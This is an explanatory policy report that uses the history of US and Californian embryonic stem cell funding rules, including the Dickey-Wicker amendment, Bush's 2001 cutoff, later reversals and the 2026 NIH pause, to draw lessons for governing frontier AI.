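# What the embryonic stem cell policy fights teach about governing speculative AI

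## What was fought over, and why compare it with AI?

Researchers take human embryonic stem cells (hESCs) from embryos a few days old. The cells can multiply in the laboratory and become any cell type in the body. A team in Wisconsin first grew them in 1998, and governments have argued ever since over whether scientists may work with them and whether taxpayers should pay. Supporters hoped for replacement tissue for people with diabetes, Parkinson's disease or failing hearts. Opponents objected that obtaining the cells meant destroying a human embryo. No patient had yet received a treatment made from the cells, so legislators were writing rules for a field whose benefits were still only predicted. The United States limited federal money, most famously through President George W. Bush's 2001 funding policy, which allowed it only for work on cells obtained before 9 August of that year. Other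 countries passed laws ranging from licensing to near-prohibition.

Artificial intelligence (AI) seems to put governments in a similar position. Companies promise cures and growth, critics warn of catastrophe, and much of what either side describes has not happened yet. The stem cell case is old enough that we can check its predictions, such as that scientists would leave and that cures would come, against the record. Whether the results apply to AI probably depends on the prediction.

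### Stem cells and cell lines

Most cells in an adult body have one job. A stem cell can copy itself and also produce cells that specialize. Stem cells differ in how many kinds of cell they can produce. Harold Varmus, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most academic basic biomedical research in the United States, explained these differences at a Senate hearing on 2 December 1998, and the U.S. Senate Committee on Appropriations' *Stem Cell Research* (1999) reproduces his testimony. In the first few divisions after fertilization, each cell can still form a complete human being. After some days the embryo becomes a blastocyst, a hollow ball of about 140 cells with a small cluster inside called the inner cell mass. The cells in this cluster are "pluripotent", meaning they can form the tissues of the body but not the placenta, so they could not grow into a baby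 even if placed in a womb. Later cells specialize further, into blood, muscle or nerve.

Adult stem cells are at the committed end. They stay in the grown body and renew tissues such as skin and blood, and doctors were already treating patients with blood-forming stem cells in 1998. James Thomson, the Wisconsin biologist who led the 1998 work, said in written testimony to the same hearing that each kind of adult stem cell can make only a limited range of cells and divide only a finite number of times, and that nobody had managed to keep them growing in culture for long. Pluripotent cells are not limited in either range or number of divisions. *Types of Stem Cells*, from A Closer Look at Stem Cells, divides them into embryonic and induced. Induced pluripotent stem cells (iPSCs) are adult cells that scientists reprogram to behave much like embryonic ones, without using an embryo. Scientists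 first made human iPSCs in 2007, years after the policy fight began.

To get embryonic stem cells, researchers grow an embryo in a dish to the blastocyst stage, separate the inner cell mass from the layer around it, and culture the inner cells under conditions that keep them dividing without specializing. If this works, the result is a cell line, a population of cells from one source that keeps multiplying and can supply many laboratories. Making a new line, called derivation, destroys the embryo, because it cannot develop without its inner cell mass. This happens only once per line, so a scientist who orders cells from an existing line years later destroys no embryo. People disagreed from the start about whether that scientist shares responsibility for the original destruction, and much of American stem cell policy came to depend on that question.

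### Thomson's experiment

Thomson's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison published its result in *Science* on 6 November 1998. The embryos came from fertility clinics. Couples had made them during treatment, no longer needed them, and gave written consent to this particular use. The team obtained 36 embryos, cultured the inner cells of 14, and ended with five cell lines. The cells later developed into cartilage, bone, muscle, nerve and gut cells, which come from all three of the basic layers that form a body. Biologists had been trying to do this for 17 years, since others first grew the same kind of cell from mice.

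No federal money went into the work. The Dickey-Wicker amendment, a rider that Congress has renewed yearly since fiscal 1996, bars federal health funds from research that creates or destroys human embryos. Geron, a biotechnology company in Menlo Park, California, supported the research instead. *Wisconsin scientists culture elusive embryonic stem cells* (Devitt, 1998), the university's announcement, reported that the foundation managing the university's patents had applied for one on the cells and that Geron held a license to develop them. Thomson still had to set up a second laboratory, duplicating the one he already had, to avoid putting the whole university's federal funding at risk. By his own estimate, in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *James Thomson and the Holy Grail*, the ban set him back about a year.

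Hopes were high from the first day, and Varmus told the senators that the research might affect almost every realm of medicine. Devitt's announcement included the scientists' caveats. The cells specialized at random into a mixture that nobody could yet control, a patient's immune system might reject transplanted tissue, and treatments were "years — perhaps more than a decade — away". Thomson thought the most likely early use was screening chemicals for useful drugs, though he told the Senate that he expected therapies within his lifetime. *Stem Cells at 20*, a retrospective from the Morgridge Institute for Research, describes him as skeptical at the outset that the work would amount to much outside science. That seems inconsistent with his 1998 statement that the cells would in the long run revolutionize transplant medicine, but he may have held the two views at different times.

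Within four weeks, Richard Doerflinger objected on behalf of the Catholic bishops, testifying at the same December hearing as Varmus and Thomson. In *Ethical Concerns Regarding New Developments in Embryo Research* (Doerflinger, 1998), he compared removing an embryo's inner cells to removing an adult's heart and lungs. His argument applied even if the research succeeded. He held that nobody should experiment on a human being who cannot consent, unless the experiment may help that individual or carries no significant risk, and that the government must follow this rule even when a couple plans to discard the embryo. He added that legislators make a moral decision on behalf of every taxpayer when they choose what to fund.

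The two sides disagreed very little about the facts. Varmus conceded that the cells deserved special ethical consideration because of where they came from, and Doerflinger accepted that medical progress was desirable. Taking the cells from embryos created both the medical hope and the moral objection, and more careful laboratory work could not separate the two. Much depended on the source of the cells. In a second experiment that autumn, John Gearhart at Johns Hopkins University grew similar cells from the tissue of aborted fetuses. He too used private money, but Varmus testified that NIH could lawfully have paid for the work because Congress had written different rules for fetal tissue.

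### Frontier AI and what "speculative" means

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can write text and software, answer questions in most fields and carry out tasks on a computer. Developers train such a model by running a program that adjusts a very large set of the model's internal numbers until it performs well on its data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, and some laws give developers extra duties when it passes a threshold. Speculative AI means the capabilities, benefits and harms that people forecast but nobody has yet observed. What counts as speculative changes as models improve. Systems that can settle a famous open problem in mathematics, or work alone through a programming job that would take a skilled person a day, were speculative in 2023 and now exist.

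Besides that shifting boundary, frontier AI differs from stem cells in what people dispute about the harm. Both sides of the stem cell debate knew that derivation destroyed an embryo every time, but they disagreed about how much that mattered. Hardly anyone doubts that an AI catastrophe would matter, but people disagree about whether one will happen. Evidence could in principle settle that disagreement, but it could not settle the one over embryos.

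### A test for whether a dynamic carries over

A dynamic here means a pattern of cause and effect that people claim to find in the stem cell story, such as restrictions driving scientists away or promises exceeding results. A dynamic carries over to AI if the conditions that produced it in the stem cell case also hold for AI. Overall resemblance doesn't matter, so a dynamic can carry over even though embryos and computer chips have almost nothing in common, and it can fail to carry over between two very similar cases.

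The procedure is close to one that political scientists use for borrowing policies between countries. *Governing controversial science* (2017), a study of how California ran its stem cell program, follows the method of Richard Rose, a scholar of comparative public policy, which is to pick a program that seems to have worked, extract a model of cause and effect from it, and estimate what the model would do elsewhere. Rose warned that "a lesson is not a photocopy of a foreign program". Studying only a success is a weakness because features that merely accompanied it can look like causes. The stem cell fights also include failures and near misses in several countries, which helps a little, but they all concern one technology.

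The claim that restricting research in one country just pushes it abroad should be checked against the stem cell case before it is applied to AI. *Governing controversial science* includes a count of stem cell papers published in *Science* and *Nature* from 1998 through 2008. Scientists based in the United States led 65 percent of the 64 papers in *Science* and 72 percent of the 134 in *Nature*, and the study concludes that American pre-eminence never waned. But the count included any paper with "stem cell" in its title or abstract, so it also covers work on mice and on adult cells. The figures make a general exodus unlikely, but embryonic research, the part under restriction, could still have shrunk or moved abroad while the total held up.

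Research will move to another country if that country permits and funds it, if the work is portable, and if the restriction at home seriously limits it. For hESCs, the first condition held in several countries. The second mostly held, since a trained scientist and a flask of cells can both cross a border. The third was weak. The American rule limited federal money but not private or state money, and Thomson had shown before any of the later policies existed that private money could be enough. Scientists also seem to stay where other scientists are, which works against moving. The same study found that the 12 rich countries with at least one of the world's top 100 universities averaged about five stem cell papers each in *Science*, while the other 18 averaged close to none.

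For frontier AI the first condition holds, since several countries want the industry. The second holds only in part, because researchers and code move easily but large computing facilities do not. The third depends on the form of the restriction. A cut in public grants would barely affect companies that pay for their own training, whereas a licensing law or a limit on chips would affect them directly. The stem cell record is poor evidence about the effects of a legal limit on training, because the American restriction was never of that kind. This is an inference, as are most comparisons between the two cases, since very few authors have compared them directly. Where a comparison names no author, this report has drawn it from the separate records.

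### Earlier comparisons and their limits

People who argue about AI policy mostly draw on two historical episodes, nuclear weapons and the 1975 Asilomar conference, and rarely mention stem cells. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested an international body for AI modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. At Asilomar, in California, about 140 scientists, lawyers, journalists and officials agreed on how to resume research on recombinant DNA, which involves splicing together genetic material from different organisms. Researchers had voluntarily halted some of these experiments before the conference.

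*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, examined nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose these four mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy their governance. This is a sensible way to test popular analogies, but it keeps attention on the usual ones and is unlikely to find neglected ones. He compared the four on whether they pose security or safety risks, whether they have both civilian and military uses, whether entry is expensive, and whether there are physical things to control. He concluded that none is a perfect analogue.

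By those criteria, stem cells look like a poor match for frontier AI. They have no obvious military use, a well-equipped university laboratory can work with them, and they pose little danger to the public. But the fights over them show what governments do when there is no consensus and little prospect of any, and Vermeer's account suggests that AI is in a similar position. He attributed the success of the Asilomar moratorium on genetic engineering partly to a small community of researchers facing a narrow, technical safety question. When scientists later called for a halt to heritable editing of human embryos, the debate included ethical questions and many more interested parties, and agreement broke down. He also observed that a proposed pause on AI development had already failed, with many of its signatories ignoring it, and that AI researchers do not share a view of the risks as the DNA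 researchers did.

History can also mislead because technologies that were never built are easy to forget. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), collected cases in which governments or inventors delayed or abandoned a promising technology, from nuclear-powered aircraft to most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs that states undertook or considered. Maas thinks people underestimate how often such restraint occurs, and that when they do notice it, they wrongly assume the technology could never have worked. In his account, past restraint by a single country was associated with long development paths that offered no profitable uses along the way, one institution's firm ownership of the technology, or public aversion. He judged all of these absent or weaker for AI. Stem cell research had a long path with almost no profitable uses along the way, and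 it met considerable public aversion, which is a reason to expect that some of the restraint governments managed there would be harder to repeat with AI.

AI Impacts, a research group, studied geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. It roughly estimated that in each case people held back from something worth hundreds of billions of dollars or more. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) found that social norms can hold back a valuable technology, especially when regulation backs them. Korzekwa's largest doubt was that it was unclear who could have profited, so perhaps nobody was strongly tempted. He wrote that how far the cases apply to AI depends on facts not yet known, such as whether powerful systems will need large facilities that inspectors can find. He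 also doubted that a taboo like the one that stopped geoengineering research early would work in a field where many people have already built careers.

Policy documents disagree about whether AI can be compared with other technologies. In *Good governance as a response to discontents?*, Ulnicane, Eke and colleagues (2021) reviewed 49 policy documents from 2016 to 2018. A White House report placed AI among other transformative technologies, while a European Parliament document rejected computers, the Internet and mobile phones even as starting points for comparison. Other documents used history selectively, praising the Internet without mentioning surveillance. Ulnicane and colleagues drew six lessons from other emerging technologies, including broad participation and a more active role for the state, but declined to make them universal recommendations because contexts and cultures differ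 too much.

One of their warnings applies especially to a comparison with stem cells. AI ethics has borrowed heavily from medical ethics, which, they argue, takes for granted that the research is worth doing and concentrates on protecting patients. For AI, that assumption is disputed. In the stem cell fight, even Doerflinger wanted the cures and asked only for another way to reach them, whereas some critics of frontier AI do not want it at all.

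## How did the United States limit the funding without banning the research?

No federal law has made it a crime to derive human embryonic stem cells or work with them. Federal rules have determined which experiments the government will fund, and presidents have changed those rules several times. Richard Doerflinger told the Senate in 1998 that legislators make a moral decision for every taxpayer when they choose what to fund, and the American argument over embryo research has mostly remained about public funding.

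### Before there were any cells

The funding limits began before anyone had isolated human embryonic stem cells. In 1973, after the Supreme Court legalized abortion nationwide in *Roe v. Wade*, the federal health department stopped funding research on living human fetuses and embryos, fearing that scientists would come to depend on abortions for material. The next year, Congress wrote a temporary halt on fetal research into law. Rules issued in 1975 let the department pay for research on in vitro fertilization (IVF), in which doctors combine egg and sperm in a dish, only after an Ethics Advisory Board had reviewed the project. The board concluded in 1979 that some embryo research could be acceptable. Its charter lapsed in 1980 and no administration appointed another, so for 13 years scientists could apply for IVF research grants, but nobody had the authority to approve them. Fertility medicine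 grew during those years on patients' fees, and its clinics later supplied the embryos from which James Thomson derived his stem cells.

Congress abolished the board requirement in 1993, and NIH asked a panel of outside experts what to fund. The Human Embryo Research Panel reported in September 1994. It advised NIH to support a range of work on embryos left over from fertility treatment, including deriving stem cells, and in a few cases to pay for creating embryos for research.

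Republicans won both houses of Congress that November, and NIH's advisers expected trouble. *The Stem Cell Debates*, a New Atlantis report by opponents of embryo-destroying research, quotes the transcript of their December meeting, in which one member suggested finding out which politicians had relatives with particular illnesses and visiting them to talk about the research. The next day President Bill Clinton ruled out federal money for creating embryos for research but left the rest of the panel's advice in place. NIH had not yet funded any of the remaining research when the new Congress intervened.

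Representatives Jay Dickey of Arkansas and Roger Wicker of Mississippi attached their rider to the health department's budget for fiscal 1996. The Dickey-Wicker amendment bars federal health money for creating embryos for research and for research in which embryos are destroyed or, in the summary by the Congressional Research Service (2009), "discarded, or knowingly subjected to certain risks of injury or death". It does not restrict private or state money. The New Atlantis' legal history, *Stem Cell Research Funding*, identifies only one substantive change since. From 1997 the definition of an embryo also covered organisms made from ordinary body cells, presumably because Scottish scientists had just announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep.

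This rider has outlasted every other rule in the stem cell fights, even though it expires unless Congress repeats it every year. It is part of a spending bill that Congress has to pass anyway, and a president who wanted to get rid of it would have to veto the whole health budget. Clinton signed the first version. The House and Senate bills for fiscal 2026 both still included it, as Section 508, according to *FY2026 Appropriations Section by Section* (2025), a summary by ERLC, the Southern Baptists' public policy arm, which supports the rider.

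### Using cells is not deriving them

The rider plainly barred the government from paying for derivation, but it left open whether the government could pay a scientist who ordered cells from a line that someone else had derived with private money. Thomson's announcement raised that question, and in January 1999 Harriet Rabb, the health department's chief lawyer, advised NIH that the government could. She argued that the rider defined an embryo as an organism and that stem cells in a dish are not an organism, so research on them is not research on embryos. The embryos had been destroyed earlier, in a separate, privately funded project.

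Rabb's reading still governs federal money. Its weak point is that federal grants can create demand for new lines. Whoever derives a line wants other laboratories to use it, and NIH pays for most of the academic laboratories that might. If federal grants are available for work on any line, however recent, private laboratories have a reason to destroy more embryos, and the separation between the two projects begins to seem like only an accounting distinction. Rabb could set this aside because the rider restricts what the money pays for. Opponents cared about what the money would encourage, and Bush later built his policy around that concern.

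NIH put the opinion into practice in guidelines issued on 25 August 2000. Grants could pay for work on lines that others had derived from frozen embryos if couples had created the embryos for fertility treatment, no longer needed them and had given informed consent. Nobody could pay the couples for the embryos, and donors could not choose which patients would benefit. Grants could not pay for derivation, for work on cells from embryos that scientists had created for research or by cloning, or for combining the cells with an embryo. The guidelines set no cutoff date, so lines derived later could also have qualified.

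George W. Bush took office in January 2001. NIH had already invited applications and chosen a group to check them against the guidelines, but the health department cancelled the group's first meeting, due in April, while the new administration reconsidered the policy. The Clinton administration had therefore allowed hESC grants without awarding any.

### The compromise of August 2001

Bush announced his decision on 9 August 2001 from his ranch in Crawford, Texas. Philbrick's Arizona State University encyclopedia article, *President George W. Bush's Announcement on Stem Cells, 9 August 2001*, identifies two central questions in the eleven-minute speech: whether an embryo is a human life, and whether embryos that clinics will destroy anyway should be put to good use. Bush presented both sides of each question, ending with the opponents' side. He spoke of friends whose children had diabetes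 and of the sister he had lost to leukemia, but held that "even the most noble ends do not justify any means".

He then allowed federal money for work on existing lines, "where the life or death decision" had already been made. The argument was that government should not encourage anyone to destroy an embryo. Funding research on an existing line does no further harm, because the embryo is already gone, and it may do some good. But the prospect of grants could be the very reason somebody derives a new line. The policy therefore needed a cutoff at the moment of the announcement, since any later date would have given laboratories time to derive new lines and qualify. The cutoff could also never move, because if scientists had expected the president to extend it every few years, they could have derived lines in anticipation.

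Bush accepted Rabb's distinction between using cells and deriving them, and he added the cutoff so that funding would not encourage further embryo destruction, a concern her reading did not address. Opponents of embryo destruction could still complain that the government was benefiting from a wrong. Supporters of the research could argue that the cutoff saved no embryos, because couples would discard their leftover ones whatever NIH did. The speech also promised $250 million for research on stem cells from other sources, such as adult tissue and umbilical cords, and a council to advise the president, which the bioethicist Leon Kass later chaired.

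In *Monitoring Stem Cell Research* (2004), the President's Council on Bioethics complained that both defenders and critics of the policy had misunderstood it from the day of the speech. The most persistent error is the claim that Bush banned the research. Senator John Kerry, running against him in 2004, denounced "a far-reaching ban on stem cell research" in a radio address. Even the Center for Genetics and Society, which follows biotechnology policy closely, introduces the subject in *Stem Cells and Public Policy* (2006) by wrongly stating that Bush "prohibited" the derivation of new lines.

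Laboratories with private money could still legally derive new human embryonic stem cell (hESC) lines immediately after Bush's speech, and several did. Douglas Melton's group at Harvard University announced 17 of them in 2004 and offered them to other scientists. Bush's policy also provided the first federal money for hESC research, so it did not cut off any existing grants. The New Atlantis puts total NIH funding under the policy at $294 million, including more than $88 million for over 250 projects in fiscal 2008.

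The law did not ban the research, but the bioethicist Arthur Caplan argued during the 2004 campaign that refusing to spend federal money on lines derived after August 2001 "is a ban", and he still thought so in 2011. His point has some force for a young professor whose salary, students and microscopes all depend on NIH, but much less for a company or for Melton, who had private backers. Caplan was describing the rule's effect on people with no other source of money, and the size of that group depended on how much other funding there was, including the large sums that some states soon offered.

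### What the rule did in laboratories

Bush promised more than 60 lines in his speech, a number that surprised the field. Philbrick cites a news article in *Science* from the following week that speculated about where the lines were and suggested that NIH had learned of unpublished ones by promising their owners confidentiality. In the end, 21 became usable. Many of the others were cells that had been taken from an embryo by the deadline but never grew into a stable line. Some owners could not or would not supply their lines to other laboratories, and other lines turned out to be duplicates.

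The policy also limited federally funded researchers to cell lines made with the techniques available in 2001. Scientists then grew hESCs on a layer of mouse cells, which supplied the factors that kept them dividing. The method suits basic research, but scientists worried that a transplant could carry an animal virus into a patient or that molecules picked up from the mouse cells would provoke the patient's immune system. Researchers soon learned to grow new lines without mouse cells, and others derived lines from embryos with inherited diseases to study those diseases. Federal grants could not pay for work on either kind of line, because eligible lines had to predate the speech. As the science advanced, the cutoff excluded more of the better cell lines, which probably explains why some scientists who welcomed the policy in 2001 opposed it a few years later.

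The lines on the list had ethical problems too. Philbrick reports that the couples who provided the embryos for some of them may not have known that researchers would use them. The rule was written out of respect for embryos, but it steered scientists toward a few lines for which the couples' consent was doubtful.

A professor who wanted to use a newer line needed private money and a way to keep it apart from federal money. NIH grants had paid for most of the freezers, incubators and microscopes in a typical university laboratory, and nobody could charge the government, even indirectly, for an experiment on an ineligible line. In its guidance, NIH asked for separate accounts but not separate buildings. Some universities still built duplicate facilities, with their own equipment and sometimes their own staff, because a mistake could have endangered grants across the institution. Thomson had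 taken the same precaution in the 1990s.

So the rule restricted more research than its text implies. A university lawyer comparing a few hundred thousand dollars of spare equipment with hundreds of millions in federal grants would tell everyone to avoid anything close to a violation. That caution discouraged experiments the policy allowed, but it didn't affect companies with no federal grants to protect.

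### Two vetoes, one order and a lawsuit

Congress tried to widen the policy. In May 2005, the House passed a bill that would have allowed federal funding for research on hESC lines regardless of when they were derived, though not for deriving them. Bill Frist, a surgeon and the Republican leader in the Senate, broke with Bush that July and supported it. The Senate passed the bill in July 2006, but Bush vetoed it, the first veto of his presidency (Congressional Research Service, 2006). The House then voted 235 to 193 to override the veto, about 50 votes short of the required two-thirds.

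Congress passed a similar bill in 2007, and Bush vetoed it too. The same day, he ordered NIH to look harder for ways to make equivalent cells without destroying embryos. Five months later, Japanese and American teams reported human iPSCs. The two bills had majorities in both houses and considerable Republican support, but they failed because Bush already had the policy he wanted. A president can keep an existing executive rule with the support of just over a third of one chamber, while Congress needs two-thirds of both to replace it over his veto.

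Bush had made his policy in a speech, so Barack Obama could reverse it without a vote in Congress. On 9 March 2009, seven weeks after taking office, he signed an order declaring that Bush's statement of August 2001 no longer had any effect. NIH wrote new guidelines by July, which resembled those of 2000. Grants could pay for work on lines derived at any date, provided that the embryos came from fertility treatment and that the couples no longer needed them and had consented freely and in writing. The Bush-era lines had to pass the consent test as well. NIH approved the first lines under the new rules that December.

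Two days after his order, Obama signed a spending bill that renewed the older Dickey-Wicker amendment, so federal money could now support research on new stem cell lines but still could not pay for creating them, as a Scientific American timeline of the dispute notes. Members of Congress introduced bills to write the Obama policy into law so that no later president could reverse it, but none passed. The Congressional Research Service pointed out in 2013 that even if one had passed, the government could not have funded the creation of new lines while the amendment remained in force.

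James Sherley and Theresa Deisher, who worked on adult stem cells, then sued the health department, headed by Kathleen Sebelius, in *Sherley v. Sebelius*. They argued that hESC projects were competing with them for NIH grants, and an appeals court accepted in 2010 that this gave them the right to sue. On the merits, they disputed Rabb's distinction. The rider forbids federal money for research in which embryos are destroyed, and they argued that hESC research is a single enterprise that starts with the destruction of an embryo, whoever pays for that stage.

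Judge Royce Lamberth agreed and on 23 August 2010 ordered the government to stop funding the work. NIH froze the grants it was about to award and told its own scientists to halt their hESC experiments. Lamberth's reading of the law would also have ruled out Bush's policy, which funded work on cells from destroyed embryos. Bush's health department had endorsed the interpretation that allowed that funding. The appeals court suspended the order on 9 September, after 17 days, and overturned it in April 2011 by two votes to one. The majority found the word "research" in the rider ambiguous. It could mean the whole history of a cell line or only the project that a grant supports, and the rider's present tense, in "are destroyed", suggested the project. The judges reasoned that courts should accept an agency's sensible interpretation of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court declined to take the case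 in January 2013.

The lawsuit did little damage, but if one appeals judge had voted the other way, the funding would probably have stopped until the Supreme Court or Congress acted. Three administrations had relied on one lawyer's reading of an ambiguous sentence that Congress renewed every year without clarifying. In 2024 the Supreme Court abandoned the doctrine that judges should defer to agencies on ambiguous laws, so NIH would be in a weaker position if the same dispute arose for the first time today.

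### The pause of 2026

Donald Trump's first administration restricted research on fetal tissue but left hESC research alone, according to *NIH fetal tissue research ban unfolding; hESC work next?* (2025), a stem cell blog article about whether hESC restrictions might follow. *US bans funding for research using aborted fetal tissue* (2026), a report in the Catholic news outlet Aleteia, describes how the fetal tissue limits were reversed under Joe Biden, then brought back in broader form on 22 January 2026, when NIH ended all support for research using tissue from elective abortions.

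The next day, NIH (2026) announced that it was pausing its review of new hESC lines for the registry, the public list of lines that its grantees may use, while it asked the public how far other methods could replace hESCs. Scientists may keep using the 503 approved lines, more than 200 of which carry mutations associated with diseases. Grants still cannot pay for deriving new lines. NIH gave practical reasons: laboratories were submitting fewer lines, it had last approved one in December 2023, and its spending on hESC research had been roughly flat since 2019 while its spending on iPSCs kept rising.

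This looks like Bush's cutoff with a much longer list of eligible lines. Existing lines are eligible and new ones are not, for now. But the official reasoning is different. Bush granted that the cells were promising and withheld money for moral reasons. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said in NIH's press release that the government should move on from "practices becoming obsolete". Whether a practice is obsolete depends on facts that scientists can check, such as whether iPSCs do the same work, and most of the questions NIH put to the public were of that kind. It asked which research areas can rely on approved lines, which need new ones, and which could not continue without hESCs.

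The replies revived the old dispute. In a letter described in Washington Examiner's *Anti-abortion Republicans call on NIH to stop human embryonic stem cell research* (2026), 23 members of Congress asked NIH to end new applications permanently and stop funding hESC research entirely. Senator Wicker, who had helped write the rider three decades earlier, was one of the group's two leaders. The members put NIH's spending on the research between 2021 and 2024 at over $1.2 billion and argued that it had delivered little. They also called it a "moral blot", an objection that would stand whatever the research produced. ISSCR (2026), the international society of stem cell scientists, called the cells irreplaceable and urged NIH to lift the pause. FASEB's *Response to Request for Information* (2026), from a federation of biological societies, made the same request but accepted that existing lines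 meet part of the need.

The comment period closed on 24 April 2026. NIH does not appear to have announced a decision since, so the pause continues without an end date. It blocks funding without anyone having to defend a permanent ban, as the lack of an ethics board did in the 1980s.

### Who has to obey a funding condition

A funding condition restricts only people who need the money. Many stem cell researchers did, because much of the important early work on hESCs took place in universities. The condition therefore slowed some of the field's leading research, even though it did not restrict Geron or its investors.

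A similar funding limit on frontier AI would miss the companies, which pay for their own training, and restrict university researchers, who depend more on public grants. Many of these researchers study how models fail or how to make them safer. If university lawyers kept them away from permitted work, as happened in the stem cell laboratories, the limit would hold back academics who were never going to train a frontier model.

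Governments have more financial leverage over AI companies as customers than as research funders. In July 2025, Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that met his standards of ideological neutrality. That is also a funding condition, and it binds a company only as far as the company wants federal contracts. A developer could sell one version to the government and another to everybody else, much as stem cell researchers kept duplicate laboratories. Keeping two versions would cost little if they differed only in a setting or a set of instructions. It could cost much more if the government set requirements for how the company trains its models, and then the condition might shape the product that everyone gets.

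A president can also try to regulate companies that take no public money by using powers Congress has already granted. Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to require developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share their safety test results. The order banned no models, but the reporting requirement applied whether or not a company took federal grants. It therefore covered more than the stem cell limits did, since those applied only to federally funded research.

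### Rules that the next president can undo

The rule's broader scope did not make it last. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office, and three days later told agencies to find and undo measures taken under it that hindered American leadership in AI. The requirement to report large training runs had lasted less than 15 months. In its last week, the Biden administration also issued limits on how many advanced AI chips companies could export to most countries. The Commerce Department withdrew them in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply.

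| Rule | Who made it | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Dickey-Wicker amendment, fiscal 1996 | Congress, in each year's budget | Still in force |
| NIH stem cell guidelines, August 2000 | NIH under Clinton | Shelved in 2001 before any grant |
| 2001 funding policy | Bush, in a speech | Obama ended it after seven years and seven months |
| Obama's stem cell order, March 2009 | Obama | In force, with new lines on hold since January 2026 |
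| Executive order on AI, October 2023 | Biden | Trump revoked it after less than 15 months |
| AI chip export limits, January 2025 | Commerce Department under Biden | Withdrawn in May 2025 before taking effect |

A president can reverse a predecessor's AI policy, as happened with stem cell funding, when Congress has not settled the matter by statute, the president can act alone, and the new president wants something different. All three conditions held for stem cells in 2001 and 2009 and for AI in January 2025. The third does not always hold. Trump could have ended the hESC grants in 2017 and didn't. Some of Biden's AI policy also survived the change of party. The government's AI Safety Institute, which tests models with the companies' cooperation, got a new name in June 2025 and kept testing. A president's opponents seem most likely to reverse a rule that he made a symbol of his politics,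 and less likely to target an office that does quiet technical work.

Policy can also change without a new president. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, from selling its H20 chip to China without a license, and by July it had said it would grant the licenses. Nothing in the stem cell fights changed that quickly. Bush kept his policy unchanged for two terms, partly because it rested on a moral position he had explained on national television. The chip rules depended on a judgment about trade and security, which an administration can revise whenever the bargaining changes.

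Executive power also has a limited range. According to a November 2026 notice on NIH's grants site, federal agencies now write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence", under an executive order from that September. A president can quickly change the vocabulary of a health agency, and the next president can change it back, but the order gives agencies no new authority over anyone outside the government.

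Reversal probably does more harm to AI rules than it did to stem cell rules, because AI develops faster. The Bush policy's seven and a half years were short compared with the time it takes to turn a cell line into a treatment, and in 2009 the field took up the newer lines that private money had produced in the meantime. AI developers release several generations of models within one presidential term. If a reporting requirement lapses for four years, the government misses information about models that will be obsolete before the requirement returns, and no later order can recover it. Companies that expect a rule to disappear after the next election also have reason to do the minimum to comply, or to delay until the rule is gone. University lawyers in 2002 couldn't do this, because a single violation could have put grants at risk across the whole institution.

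## What did the states do when Washington held back?

A president can cancel a predecessor's funding rule but doesn't control how states spend their own money. From 2004, several states funded stem cell research, including work that the 2001 federal funding policy excluded, while a few others banned some of it. California's program, created in response to that policy, was by far the largest. It continued after the policy ended, and in 2026 it approved the largest research budget in its history.

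### How California came to pay

Irving Weissman, a Stanford stem cell scientist who helped lead the California campaign, traced its origin to a 2002 National Academy of Sciences report on cloning, according to Russo's *Follow the Money* (2005). The report described putting the nucleus of a patient's cell into an egg, growing an embryo from it, and taking stem cells that carry the patient's disease, so that scientists could watch the disease develop in a dish. Federal money could not pay for this technique, known as therapeutic cloning. Janet and Jerry Zucker, Hollywood producers whose child had diabetes, asked Weissman to teach them about stem cells and then formed an advocacy group. State senator Deborah Ortiz suggested that California support what NIH would not. Robert Klein, who also had a child with diabetes, took over the campaign, and Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger, a Republican like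 Bush, endorsed it.

California's legislature had passed laws supporting the research in 2002 and 2003 but had provided no money (Greely, 2006, *Moving Human Embryonic Stem Cells from Legislature to Lab*). Supporters of the research then took a proposed law directly to the voters, which Californians can do by collecting enough signatures. In November 2004, after a campaign that promised cures and savings, voters passed Proposition 71 by 59 percent to 41. It allowed the state to borrow $3 billion by selling bonds and spend it over ten years, at a total cost of about $6 billion with interest. A new agency, the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine (CIRM), would award the money.

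CIRM had to favor research that the federal government did not fully support, and unlike NIH it could pay for derivation and therapeutic cloning. Scientists from outside California would judge the applications. The legislature could not amend the law that created CIRM for three years, and after that only with 70 percent of each house. This made it harder for state politicians to end CIRM than it was for Obama to end Bush's funding rule.

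### Lawsuits that lost and still delayed

Anti-abortion and anti-tax groups sued, arguing that the state was handing public money to a body it did not properly control. They lost in every court, but investors would not buy bonds that a judge might void, so for more than a year CIRM had almost nothing to spend. Private donors and foundations pledged $45 million in loans, and in April 2006 CIRM awarded its first grants, $12 million for training young scientists (Gross 2007, *Stem Cell Promise, Interrupted*). After Bush vetoed the federal stem cell bill that July, Schwarzenegger lent the agency $150 million from the state's general fund. Research grants followed in early 2007. Bioethics Today reported that the state's Supreme Court had refused to hear the final appeal, which allowed the state to sell the bonds.

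By August 2007, California had committed more than $200 million to hESC research. Fossett's *Who's funding stem cell research?* (2007) estimates that NIH was spending roughly $40 million a year on it, about six percent of its stem cell budget. "Without George Bush, this agency would not exist," David Jensen, who has followed California's stem cell agency for years on his blog, the California Stem Cell Report, told KFF Health News in *The Last Decade's Culture Wars*.

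### An agency that outlived its reason

CIRM's critics have mostly objected to who sits on its board. Proposition 71 gave seats on the 29-member board to universities, patient groups and the biotechnology industry, and the universities with seats were also the most likely to apply for grants. Members did not vote on their own institutions' applications, and outside scientists scored them, but the same small group of institutions still set the priorities and benefited from them. The Little Hoover Commission, a state watchdog, urged changes in 2009. The Institute of Medicine, which CIRM had paid to review the program, recommended in 2012 that most members be independent of the grantees. The board kept its size, but members whose institutions could receive money agreed to stop voting on individual awards.

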